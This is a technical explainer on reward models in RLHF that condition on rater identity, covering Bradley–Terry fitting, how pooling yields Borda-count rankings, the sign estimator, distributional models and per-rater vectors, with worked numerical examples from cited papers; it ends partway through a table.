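# Reward models conditioned on rater identity in preference learning

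## How reward models learn from many raters, and what a rater tag adds

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Papers also call raters annotators, labelers or users. A training set usually contains choices from dozens or thousands of raters. A pooled reward model learns from all of them with no record of who made each choice. A rater-conditioned reward model also takes the rater's identity as input, so it can score the same response differently for different raters.

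### From comparisons to a trained model

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used it in three steps to train language models to summarise Reddit posts.

1. They sampled pairs of summaries and paid people to choose the better one.
2. They trained a reward model to predict those choices. It began as a language model, to which they added a final layer that outputs a single number.
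3. They used that number as the reward in reinforcement learning. The language model (the "policy") writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because the reward model's scores mean little for text unlike anything in its training data.

The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

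$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the reward. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the $r$ that makes the raters' actual choices most probable, which means minimising the average of this loss, where $y_+$ is the response the rater chose and $y_-$ the one the rater turned down:

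$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we will use throughout. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply begins "May the love and support of your faith bring you strength", and the other begins "Remember that healing takes time". Suppose the reward model gives the faith reply 1.2 and the secular reply 0.4. The difference is 0.8 and $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the faith reply 69% of the time. If the rater chooses it, the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ and training moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chooses the secular reply, the loss is $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ and training moves the scores closer together, with a gradient a bit more than twice as large.

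Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would have given the same predictions. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, comparisons determine only differences in reward, so a score has no meaning on its own.

### What the tag adds

A rater tag is an identifier on each comparison. It adds one column to the data:

| | Prompt $x$ | Chosen $y_+$ | Rejected $y_-$ | Rater $u$ |
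|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a tag | I'm struggling with a loss | Faith reply | Secular reply | |
| With a tag | I'm struggling with a loss | Faith reply | Secular reply | 17 |

The tag need not reveal who rater 17 is. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, ask only for non-identifying IDs, and regard this as a small demand, since some particular person made each choice and the usual dataset merely leaves that out. In the notation of Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, the reward then changes from $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,y,u)$, and the Bradley–Terry rule becomes

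$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x,u) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1,u) - r(x,y_2,u)\big)$$

If rater 17 chooses the faith reply and rater 42 chooses the secular one, a pooled model still has only one difference $d$ to set for the pair. Its total loss on the two choices is $-\ln\sigma(d) - \ln\sigma(-d)$, which has a minimum of 1.39 at $d = 0$. The pooled model therefore does best by scoring the replies equally, which matches neither rater's opinion. A rater-conditioned model can set the difference to $+2$ for rater 17 and $-2$ for rater 42, which reduces the total loss to 0.25.

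The lower loss means only that the model can reproduce both choices. The loss would fall by the same amount if rater 42 had pressed the wrong button. Whether the model should reproduce both choices depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Why two raters disagree

Raters may also disagree because they want different things. Rater 17, who is religious, finds the faith reply consoling, while rater 42, who is not, finds it presumptuous, even though both have read the two replies properly. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how much disagreement is of this kind. They took two datasets in which several raters had judged each pair, read samples of the disputed pairs, and assigned one or more causes to each. Differences in length contributed to 38% of disputed pairs in one dataset and 44% in the other, and factual errors or broken output to 14% and 24%.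 They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preference and that treating it as noise is a mistake.

The conclusion is plausible, but the method favors it. The researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, where near-random choices are probably most common. They also inferred the causes by reading the responses, which can show that one response is longer than the other but not that a rater had stopped paying attention.

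Some apparent disagreement comes from the rating scale. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people score responses with a slider, recorded as a number from 1 to 100. Suppose rater 17 gives the faith reply 95 and the secular reply 70, while rater 23 gives them 60 and 50. Both prefer the faith reply, but rater 17's lower score is above rater 23's higher one, so a model that learned from raw scores would treat this as a large difference of opinion. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Asking raters only which reply is better removes most of the problem, but some of it remains if they can answer "about the same", because people differ in how large a difference they will still call a tie.

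Raters also know different things. Suppose the secular reply also describes grief as passing through five fixed stages. A rater who has worked in bereavement counselling knows that the evidence for a fixed sequence is poor, and marks the reply down. Another rater believes the five stages are established fact and finds the reply informative. Their disagreement may well be due to this difference in knowledge.

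Raters can also be careless. Rater 42 might skim the opening words of each reply, or click on the left-hand one out of habit. A survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), *Beyond Consensus*, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons.

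Suppose a rater gives their usual answer with probability $p$ each time, independently. The two sessions then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8. Two different raters with identical tastes and the same $p$ would also agree only 68% of the time, so about a third of comparisons could produce disagreement without any difference in taste. The sample is tiny, with a standard error of at least five percentage points, and not all of the inconsistency is carelessness. The unreliable choices were those that participants had first marked "slightly better", and in some of those pairs the two options may have been about equally good. Still, raters seem to hold some of their preferences weakly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes experiments in which annotators failed to notice when their recorded preferences had been swapped.

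A rater's judgement may depend on the day. For example, rater 42 might choose the warmer faith reply after hours of labelling distressing material, but the secular one the next morning. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write this as a reward $r(x,y \mid s)$ that depends on the rater's state $s$. If states vary at random around a rater's ordinary judgement, their effects average out over many comparisons, but they may not average out if a whole workforce labels under the same strain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a way to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect. A rater tag alone would not reveal it, since rater 42 has the same tag on both days. Detecting it would also require at least the time of each choice.

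### The careful rater

A careful rater is an idealised rater with enough time, knowledge and attention to stand by the judgement on reflection. If all the raters above were careful, several of their disputes would disappear. Nobody would skim, misclick or let a bad shift decide the answer, and everyone would know what the counsellor knows about the five stages. Two careful raters might still use the scale differently, one giving 95 and the other 60 to mean the same thing, but this isn't a disagreement about the replies. The difference between a religious rater and a secular one would remain, because more time and better information would give rater 42 no reason to want the faith reply.

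*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It treats inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes as noise that better procedures can remove, and disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience as signal that researchers should keep. The careful rater is a somewhat stricter standard, because reflection can change tastes too. Kirk and colleagues mention people who want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm. Some of them would presumably drop the wish after looking at the evidence, and others would keep it, so we can't tell whether a preference is a taste or a mistake just from what it is about.

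Results from Stiennon and colleagues suggest that more careful rating may reduce disagreement. When the researchers compared summaries, they agreed with one another about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time in cases they had discussed. This is weak evidence about careful raters in general, because the researchers were colleagues who had written a shared standard for a good summary, and discussion can produce agreement through deference as well as insight. There is less reason to expect convergence on questions of value. Kirk and colleagues found a cluster of near-identical prompts asking whether God exists, from seven religious and seven irreligious participants, and report that people's preferences over responses still differed when the topic was held fixed.

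Many rater-conditioned methods divide the reward into two parts:

$$r(x,y,u) = r_{\text{shared}}(x,y) + r_{\text{specific}}(x,y,u)$$

The shared component is the same for every rater, and the rater-specific component holds whatever is peculiar to rater $u$. If slips, gaps in knowledge and personal quirks all went into the rater-specific component, the shared component would be closer than a pooled score to what careful raters have in common. The equation does not guarantee this, and the method may only split one reward into many. For example, if most raters believe in the five stages of grief, their mistake goes into the shared component, and the counsellor's correct judgement goes into the rater-specific one.

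### The datasets

Three of the commonly used datasets have real raters. PRISM, from Kirk and colleagues, contains slider ratings from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, collected in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A pseudonymous ID links each participant to their ratings. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people seldom judged the same pair of responses, and the median participant supplied only 19 comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports inconsistent ratings in PRISM and suggests that not all of them express stable preferences.

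Community Alignment, from Zhang, Milli and colleagues, is larger, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. The median person made 67 comparisons, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The researchers had a model write responses that represent different values, because ordinary sampling rarely produces them. In their tests, only 15% of sets of four ordinary samples included a response leaning towards traditional values. A reward model cannot use a tag to learn that rater 17 likes faith-based replies if rater 17 never sees one. The researchers' method probably makes disagreement more common in this dataset than in everyday use.

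Reddit TL;DR is the set of 64,832 summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Its raters trained for the task and followed shared written criteria, which left less room for personal taste. They agreed with each other 72% of the time. Dong and colleagues use data from the five raters who contributed the most comparisons.

The other three datasets are synthetic, and their "raters" are rules or models. Dong and colleagues note that synthetic raters are perfectly consistent by construction. They never tire or misclick, so all their disagreement simulates differences in taste. These datasets can therefore test whether a method separates tastes, but not whether it removes errors caused by carelessness.

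In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) build each simulated user as a weighted average of ten existing reward models. They do not claim that these simulated users represent people faithfully. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) create the P-SOUPS data by having GPT-4 choose between responses under six instructions that form three opposed pairs. For example, one instruction asks for a response that an elementary school student can easily understand, and its opposite asks for one that only a PhD student in the field could understand. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) treats the six instructions as six user IDs.

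UltraFeedback-P comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). It takes responses rated separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and treats each attribute as a user. For example, the honesty user always prefers the response with the higher honesty rating. *CoPL* (2025) describes its two versions. UF-P-4 keeps all four users and drops the pairs on which they all agree. UF-P-2 keeps two users and only the pairs on which they disagree, so the data contains no common judgement for a shared component to learn.

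## What a reward model learns when raters are pooled

With one rater on each side, a pooled reward model scores the faith reply and the secular reply equally, but most disputes are less even. One side may have more raters while the other has stronger preferences. Training averages the raters' choice probabilities, not their rewards, so the response with the higher average reward can get the lower pooled score.

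### An average of choice probabilities

Suppose a share $p$ of raters choose response A over response B. If the pooled model sets a score difference of $d$, its average loss on the pair is

$$-p\ln\sigma(d) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-d)$$

The derivative with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$. If each rater $u$ follows the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference $\Delta_u$ of their own, then $p$ is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ over raters:

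$$\sigma(d) = \mathbb{E}_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]$$

Let A be the faith reply and B the secular one. For 60% of raters A is better by 2 units, and for the other 40% it is worse by 4. The majority choose A with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and the minority with probability $\sigma(-4) = 0.018$, so

$$p = 0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.018 = 0.536$$

The pooled model scores A 0.14 units higher than B, although the mean reward difference, $0.6 \times 2 - 0.4 \times 4 = -0.4$, favours B.

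The two disagree because $\sigma$ flattens out. Raters at $-4$ already reject A 98% of the time, so they can't reject it much more often. If they disliked it by 40 units instead of 4, the mean difference would fall to $-14.8$, but $p$ only to 0.528.

More data would not help. If every rater found A better by 0.14 units, A would also win 53.6% of comparisons, and the mean difference would be positive. The two populations produce identical anonymous choices, so no method that uses only those choices can distinguish between them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this problem arises whenever the function from reward differences to choice probabilities is nonlinear.

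Where the mean reward and the pooled score disagree, I would not assume that the mean is closer to what careful raters would endorse, although much of this literature treats it as the right target and the pooled score as a distortion of it. A reward difference of 4 units means that a rater makes the same choice 98% of the time, but the rater may not care much about that choice. For example, someone who always picks the reply without a spelling mistake has a large reward difference over a small matter.

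### Borda count

A prompt usually has more than two possible responses, and the scores must put them all in one order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which order a pooled model learns. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the rater's mood, the labelling instructions and, when the data has no tags, the rater's identity.

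They proved that pooling under hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that takes its name from the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. The Borda count of a response $a$ is the average probability that a rater prefers it to a response drawn from the candidate set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $P(a \succ b)$ is the average over raters, and a response compared with itself counts as ½. The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

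$$\sum_{b}\sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b} P(a \succ b)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count times the number of responses. The left-hand side increases with $r(a)$, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly from the candidates, and a reward model that can give each response any score. It also covers some cases in which pooling works well. If raters' deviations from the mean reward are independent and have the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the Borda order matches the order of mean rewards. Random slips, such as occasional misclicks, roughly fit this description. They shrink the differences between scores without changing the ranking, so a developer worried only about such slips has little need for rater tags.

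When raters differ in taste and each always chooses the response they like more, Borda count in effect replaces each reward with its percentile among all that rater's rewards and then averages the percentiles, so extreme rewards lose most of their influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The pooled model learns to leave the grant out, which badly hurts the few who need it. They also warn that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

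Borda count also favours compromises. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of rater and summaries of three lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
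| Borda count | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

The medium summary has the lowest mean reward and the highest Borda count. Its lead is tiny, but reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can turn a small lead into a large change in what the policy writes.

The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third response in the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited comparisons. To see how often this might matter, they estimated rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, treating political groups as the rater types. Some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top option in 136. These results come from survey answers, but chatbot data has a similar weakness. A language model may produce ten paraphrases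 of one answer and a single version of another, and Halpern and colleagues explain that such near-duplicates can shift the scores of the other responses.

Real reward models cannot score each response independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward linear in fixed features can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. This happens when misranking that pair lets the model fit other pairs better, and it does not depend on any rater having extreme preferences.

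### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the ranking by mean reward without using rater tags. They begin with a different description of the pooled fit. Suppose each rater has a vector $\beta$ of weights on the features of a response, and the feature difference $X$ between paired responses follows a normal distribution. The pooled vector then points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' vectors. Each rater's weight is the average over pairs of $\sigma'(X^\top\beta)$, the variance of that rater's choice on a pair, so decisive raters get less weight than hesitant ones.

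Aouad and colleagues' further claim that the most decisive raters have no influence in the limit seems too strong. For large $\beta$, the weight falls in proportion to $1/\lVert\beta\rVert$, so the product of weight and vector approaches a fixed size, not zero. A very decisive rater still has influence, but being even more decisive adds almost nothing to it.

Their correction assumes that raters are symmetric around the mean, so that each rater whose rewards depart from it is matched by another whose rewards depart equally in the opposite direction. These departures then cancel, and the response with the higher mean reward wins more than half of the choices. The size of that majority can still be a misleading measure of the difference in mean reward.

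The ordinary loss uses that size because minimizing it fits the model's predictions to 53% and 90% as closely as possible. Aouad and colleagues replace it with a loss that depends only on whether the model scores the chosen response higher. This loss has no useful gradient, so in practice they use a smooth approximation and sharpen it during training.

An example in the paper's appendix shows the error that the sign estimator corrects. Half the raters have weights $(2,-1)$ on two features and the other half have $(0,1)$, so the population is symmetric about its mean, $(1,0)$. The second group is less decisive and counts for more in the pooled fit, which by my calculation tilts the pooled vector about 13 degrees towards that group. Given enough data, the sign estimator recovers the correct direction.

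Researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini simulated each person from a summary of a real person's survey answers, and gave a probability of preferring one response to the other for 43,834 pairs. Compared with the pooled fit, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned vector and the true mean from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs on which the model disagreed with the mean from 12% to 8%. When the researchers increased the variance between people's preferences twelvefold, disagreement was 18% with the pooled fit and 11% with the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a mixture model that used data on which comparisons came from the same person, though each person supplied only five comparisons.

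These are decent gains for a change of loss function, and they came from a simulated population that did not exactly satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the method cannot help with the faith reply, where raters are not symmetric about the mean (60% are 2.4 units above it and 40% are 3.6 units below). A wins 53.6% of choices there, and the sign estimator also prefers A.

Plain pooling agreed with the mean on 88% of pairs in this test. Shirali and colleagues found a similar figure, 89.6%, when they trained a reward model on pooled labels from three simulated types of rater, who liked long, short and medium-length text respectively.

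### Predicting a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues took another approach, which was to keep pooling but have the model report where hidden context matters. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each response. In the mean-and-variance version the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the loss when a rater prefers $a$ to $b$ is

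$$-\ln\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A categorical version spreads probability over a fixed set of reward values. If raters split on a response, the model can give it a large $s$ instead of only moving its score towards the others.

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, and the reward models received no information about which instruction applied. The researchers then tested each model on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful response above the safe one. For the risk-averse rows, they scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted score distribution.

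| Model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

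Predicting a spread did not by itself reduce the harmful choices, and both versions did somewhat worse than the ordinary model until the researchers penalised the spread. The hidden context was unusually clear-cut because two explicit instructions conflicted. The experiment was influential as an early demonstration that a model can detect a conflict nobody labelled, but it provides less evidence about whether the same model could detect differences between people who were all following one instruction.

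### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues looked at that harder case in *Diverging Preferences* (2024). By their definition, raters were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. Besides length and errors, they found that formatting contributed to disagreement on 20% of the divided pairs in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Prompts with more than one reasonable reading contributed to 20% and 22%, respectively. In MultiPref, raters also disagreed about how a chatbot should refuse, for instance whether it should lecture the user.

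They then trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama-3-8B and tested them on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The models' scores for the two responses in a pair differed about as much when raters disagreed as when they agreed. This is partly because developers often took a majority vote before training, which treats a 53.6% majority as unanimous. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered the average predicted probability of the favoured response from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where raters agreed, so the model became less confident in general, not specifically where raters disagreed.

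Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score difference could detect pairs that divided raters. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a random divided pair above a random agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

This is consistent with the derivation above, in which an even split gives a difference of zero, because that result assumes many labels per pair and a model free to fit each pair. On an unseen pair, the model has to predict the split from the text. If most raters like longer answers, the model will probably learn to reward length. It will then be confident when comparing a long answer with a short one, which is the kind of pair people disagree about.

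The mean-and-variance loss of Siththaranjan and colleagues detected divided pairs a little better, at 0.55 and 0.57, but it predicted only 53% of choices on MultiPref correctly, compared with 65% for the Bradley–Terry model trained on the same labels. Zhang and colleagues also used ties and the distinction between slight and strong preferences, which raised the detection scores to a still weak 0.62 and 0.58 with no loss of accuracy.

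### Why comparisons do not determine the spread

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, note that comparisons don't determine the scale or zero point of the mean-and-variance model. Multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number changes none of the predicted choices. For example, means of 1 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 predict the same choices as means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10.

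Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier can even differ between prompts. A model may therefore predict a larger spread for a question about grief than for one about Python even if people don't disagree more about grief. If a prompt has only two responses, the data gives a single probability, which is not enough to determine the difference in means and both standard deviations.

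Fang and colleagues fix the scale with anchors. Each response gets two extra yes-or-no labels, saying whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of a yes, and $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are $-1$ and $1$, and a response passes the lower 84% of the time and the higher 50% of the time. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 2$ and $\mu = 1$. Training adds the loss on these labels to the loss on comparisons.

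Among models trained on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry reached 71.7% accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, while the mean-and-variance model reached 73.2% without anchors and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them. The gains were less consistent on another benchmark, PPE-P, where Bradley–Terry reached 59.3% and one of the anchored models reached 58.2%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from measuring disagreement, because the anchor labels, which came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models, also gave the new model extra information about quality. Each label also comes from a single automated judge, so the estimated spread may reflect how hard that judge's score is to predict rather than how much people differ. Labels from many human raters would be a better test, and the mathematics would work equally well with them.

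*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that, under a standard model of decision-making, raters' choices and the time each choice took are together enough to recover the raters' mean preference when the choices alone are not.

Shirali and colleagues use a very weak rater tag, which records only that two comparisons came from the same person. If every rater compared A and B twice and all were indifferent, 25% would choose A both times. If the reward difference between A and B were $+4$ for half the raters and $-4$ for the other half, A would still win 50% of all choices, but 48% of raters would choose it both times. In practice, raters don't have to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on linked pairs of different comparisons can estimate the probability that a rater would choose A both times. Shirali and colleagues use this probability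 to approximate the variance in rewards and partly correct the pooled fit. They also prove that, without any information about the raters, no estimator in a broad class covering most practical methods can learn this variance reliably.

### Choosing after the rater is known

A full rater tag allows something more, which is to give different people different responses. Barreto and colleagues, whose own method learns features that raters weight differently, explain the advantage as a game. A player picks one of two responses, and a randomly drawn rater then either prefers it or does not. Let $z(u)$ be the probability that rater $u$ prefers A. A player who must pick before seeing the rater can do no better than the overall favourite, which succeeds with probability $\max(\mathbb{E}[z], 1-\mathbb{E}[z])$. A player who sees the rater first can pick that rater's favourite, and

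$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z,1-z)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\,1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big)$$

The inequality holds because $\max(z,1-z)$ is at least $z$ and at least $1-z$ for every rater, so its average is at least the average of either. The two sides are equal when all raters lean the same way. For the faith reply, picking before seeing the rater succeeds 53.6% of the time, and picking afterward succeeds $0.6 \times 0.881 + 0.4 \times 0.982 = 92.1\%$.

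The player in this game knows $z(u)$ exactly, but a real model has to estimate it, often from a few dozen choices. Relying on a bad estimate can give worse results than always choosing the overall favourite. Barreto and colleagues accept that a model that ignores identity is often better when raters agree, because it needs less data.

Success in the game also means only that the rater prefers the response. A rater who believes that grief has five fixed stages will prefer a reply that describes them, so a player who knows the rater believes this scores a point by describing the stages.

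## Rater tags, rater vectors and low-rank rewards

Picking a response for a particular rater requires an estimate of that rater's reward, so the calculation has to use the rater's tag. The tag can enter at the start, as part of the prompt, or at the end, as a set of weights on features of the response.

### The identifier in the prompt

The simplest method, which Dong and colleagues call conditional reward modeling, puts the rater's ID in front of the prompt, for example "Rater 17: I'm struggling with a loss", and trains the network with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The architecture stays the same because the network turns the ID into vectors, as it does with any other text. Those vectors can influence how it scores the reply.

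At first, nothing in the tags distinguishes rater 17's tastes from rater 18's, and the network has to learn each rater's tastes through parameters that all raters share. When Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, the rater-tag method failed to learn the conflicting preferences in P-SOUPS, and more training data did not help.

Researchers had already tried identifiers on other language tasks. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, on three datasets written by crowdworkers. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, and the task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose on all three when the input included the ID of the worker who wrote the example, although the gain on CommonsenseQA was not statistically significant.

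| Dataset | Without ID | With ID |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Geva and colleagues then tested models on workers who were absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA they held out five groups of workers, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed. To check whether the new workers had simply written harder questions, they moved 10% to 30% of one worker's examples into the training set. On both question-answering datasets, accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points, so the lower accuracy was mostly due to the model's unfamiliarity with the worker.

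These workers wrote the examples, and their writing habits made the answers easier to predict. A rater who only chooses between two replies leaves no such trace in the text. But BERT could often tell from the text alone which of the most productive workers had written it, so a reward model may also condition on identity without a tag. This could happen with PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts. If a prompt's style or topic helps predict who will judge the replies, even a pooled reward model can learn to use that information.

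Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, ran a test closer to preference learning, in which people rated texts that others had written. They trained Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict how each person would rate a text for qualities such as politeness or offensiveness. For people in the training data, an ID in the input improved predictions much more than age, gender, race and education did. Neither helped with new people, although demographics, unlike an unfamiliar ID, might have. In the training data, demographics had helped mainly with people whose combination of attributes was unique, so their demographics had served as another ID.

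An identifier in the text can therefore work with real raters, at least those in the model's training data. It's unclear why it worked here and failed on P-SOUPS.

### A learned vector for each rater

A rater vector gives each rater some parameters of their own. In *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, Li and colleagues keep a table with one vector per rater, which they build from two parts:

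$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

Each rater $u$ has a vector $e_u = e_0 + o_u$, where $e_0$ is shared by all raters and $o_u$ is specific to rater $u$. The model places $e_u$ before the embedded prompt and response, as if it were another word, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network. For a rater with no learned offset, the model uses $e_0$ alone.

The loss for each comparison has two terms, where $u_0$ stands for the generic rater:

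$$-\alpha\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,u)-r(x,y_-,u)\big)-(1-\alpha)\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_+,u_0)-r(x,y_-,u_0)\big)$$

The first term trains the model to predict rater 17's choice from rater 17's vector. The second trains it to predict the same choice from the generic vector. Since the second term does this for every rater's choices, it is the pooled loss.

Li and colleagues say the generic vector captures what raters have in common, such as preferences about factuality and safety. It would capture those, but where raters disagree it would also learn the same compromise as a pooled model.

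The loss still needs the generic term, because the rater-specific term cannot determine $e_0$. If we add a vector to $e_0$ and subtract it from every $o_u$, each $e_u$ stays the same, and so does the rater-specific term. But the score for a new rater would change, because it depends on $e_0$ alone.

Li and colleagues tested the model on Reddit TL;DR. They trained it on 23,292 comparisons by the ten most active raters, then measured its pairwise accuracy on held-out comparisons, 4,921 by the same raters and 11,373 by others. In the clustered version, each rater's vector is a weighted combination of five shared vectors.

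| Model | $\alpha$ | Ten known raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | – | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| Individual vectors | 1 | 58.59% | 57.10% |
| Individual vectors | 0.5 | 61.72% | 60.65% |
| Clustered vectors | 1 | 58.79% | 59.94% |
| Clustered vectors | 0.5 | 59.66% | 59.90% |

With individual vectors and $\alpha = 0.5$, accuracy was 1.45 points above the pooled model for both known and new raters. The model had no information about the new raters' tastes, so the gain for them must have another source. Perhaps the offsets absorbed some of the ten raters' peculiarities and left a better generic score, which is the main hope for a shared component. Chance is also a plausible explanation, because by a rough calculation the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.7 points for known raters and 0.5 for new ones, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

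### Rewards as weighted features

Li and colleagues mention that the rater vector could instead enter at the end of the network, where an inner product with the last hidden layer would give the score. In 2025 three teams independently developed methods of roughly this kind. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use nearly the same formula:

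$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot w_u = \sum_{k=1}^{d}\phi_k(x,y)\,w_{u,k}$$

The network $\phi$ outputs $d$ numbers for a response instead of one. These numbers are the response's features, and they are the same for every rater. The rater vector $w_u$ contains the weight of each feature for rater $u$.

Suppose there are two features, religious language and advice, and three raters. Rater 17 has weights $(3, 1)$, rater 42 has $(-1, 1)$, and rater 5, who is indifferent to religious language, has $(0, 2)$. A third reply offers both a prayer and advice.

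| Reply | Religious language | Advice | Rater 17 | Rater 42 | Rater 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Secular | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
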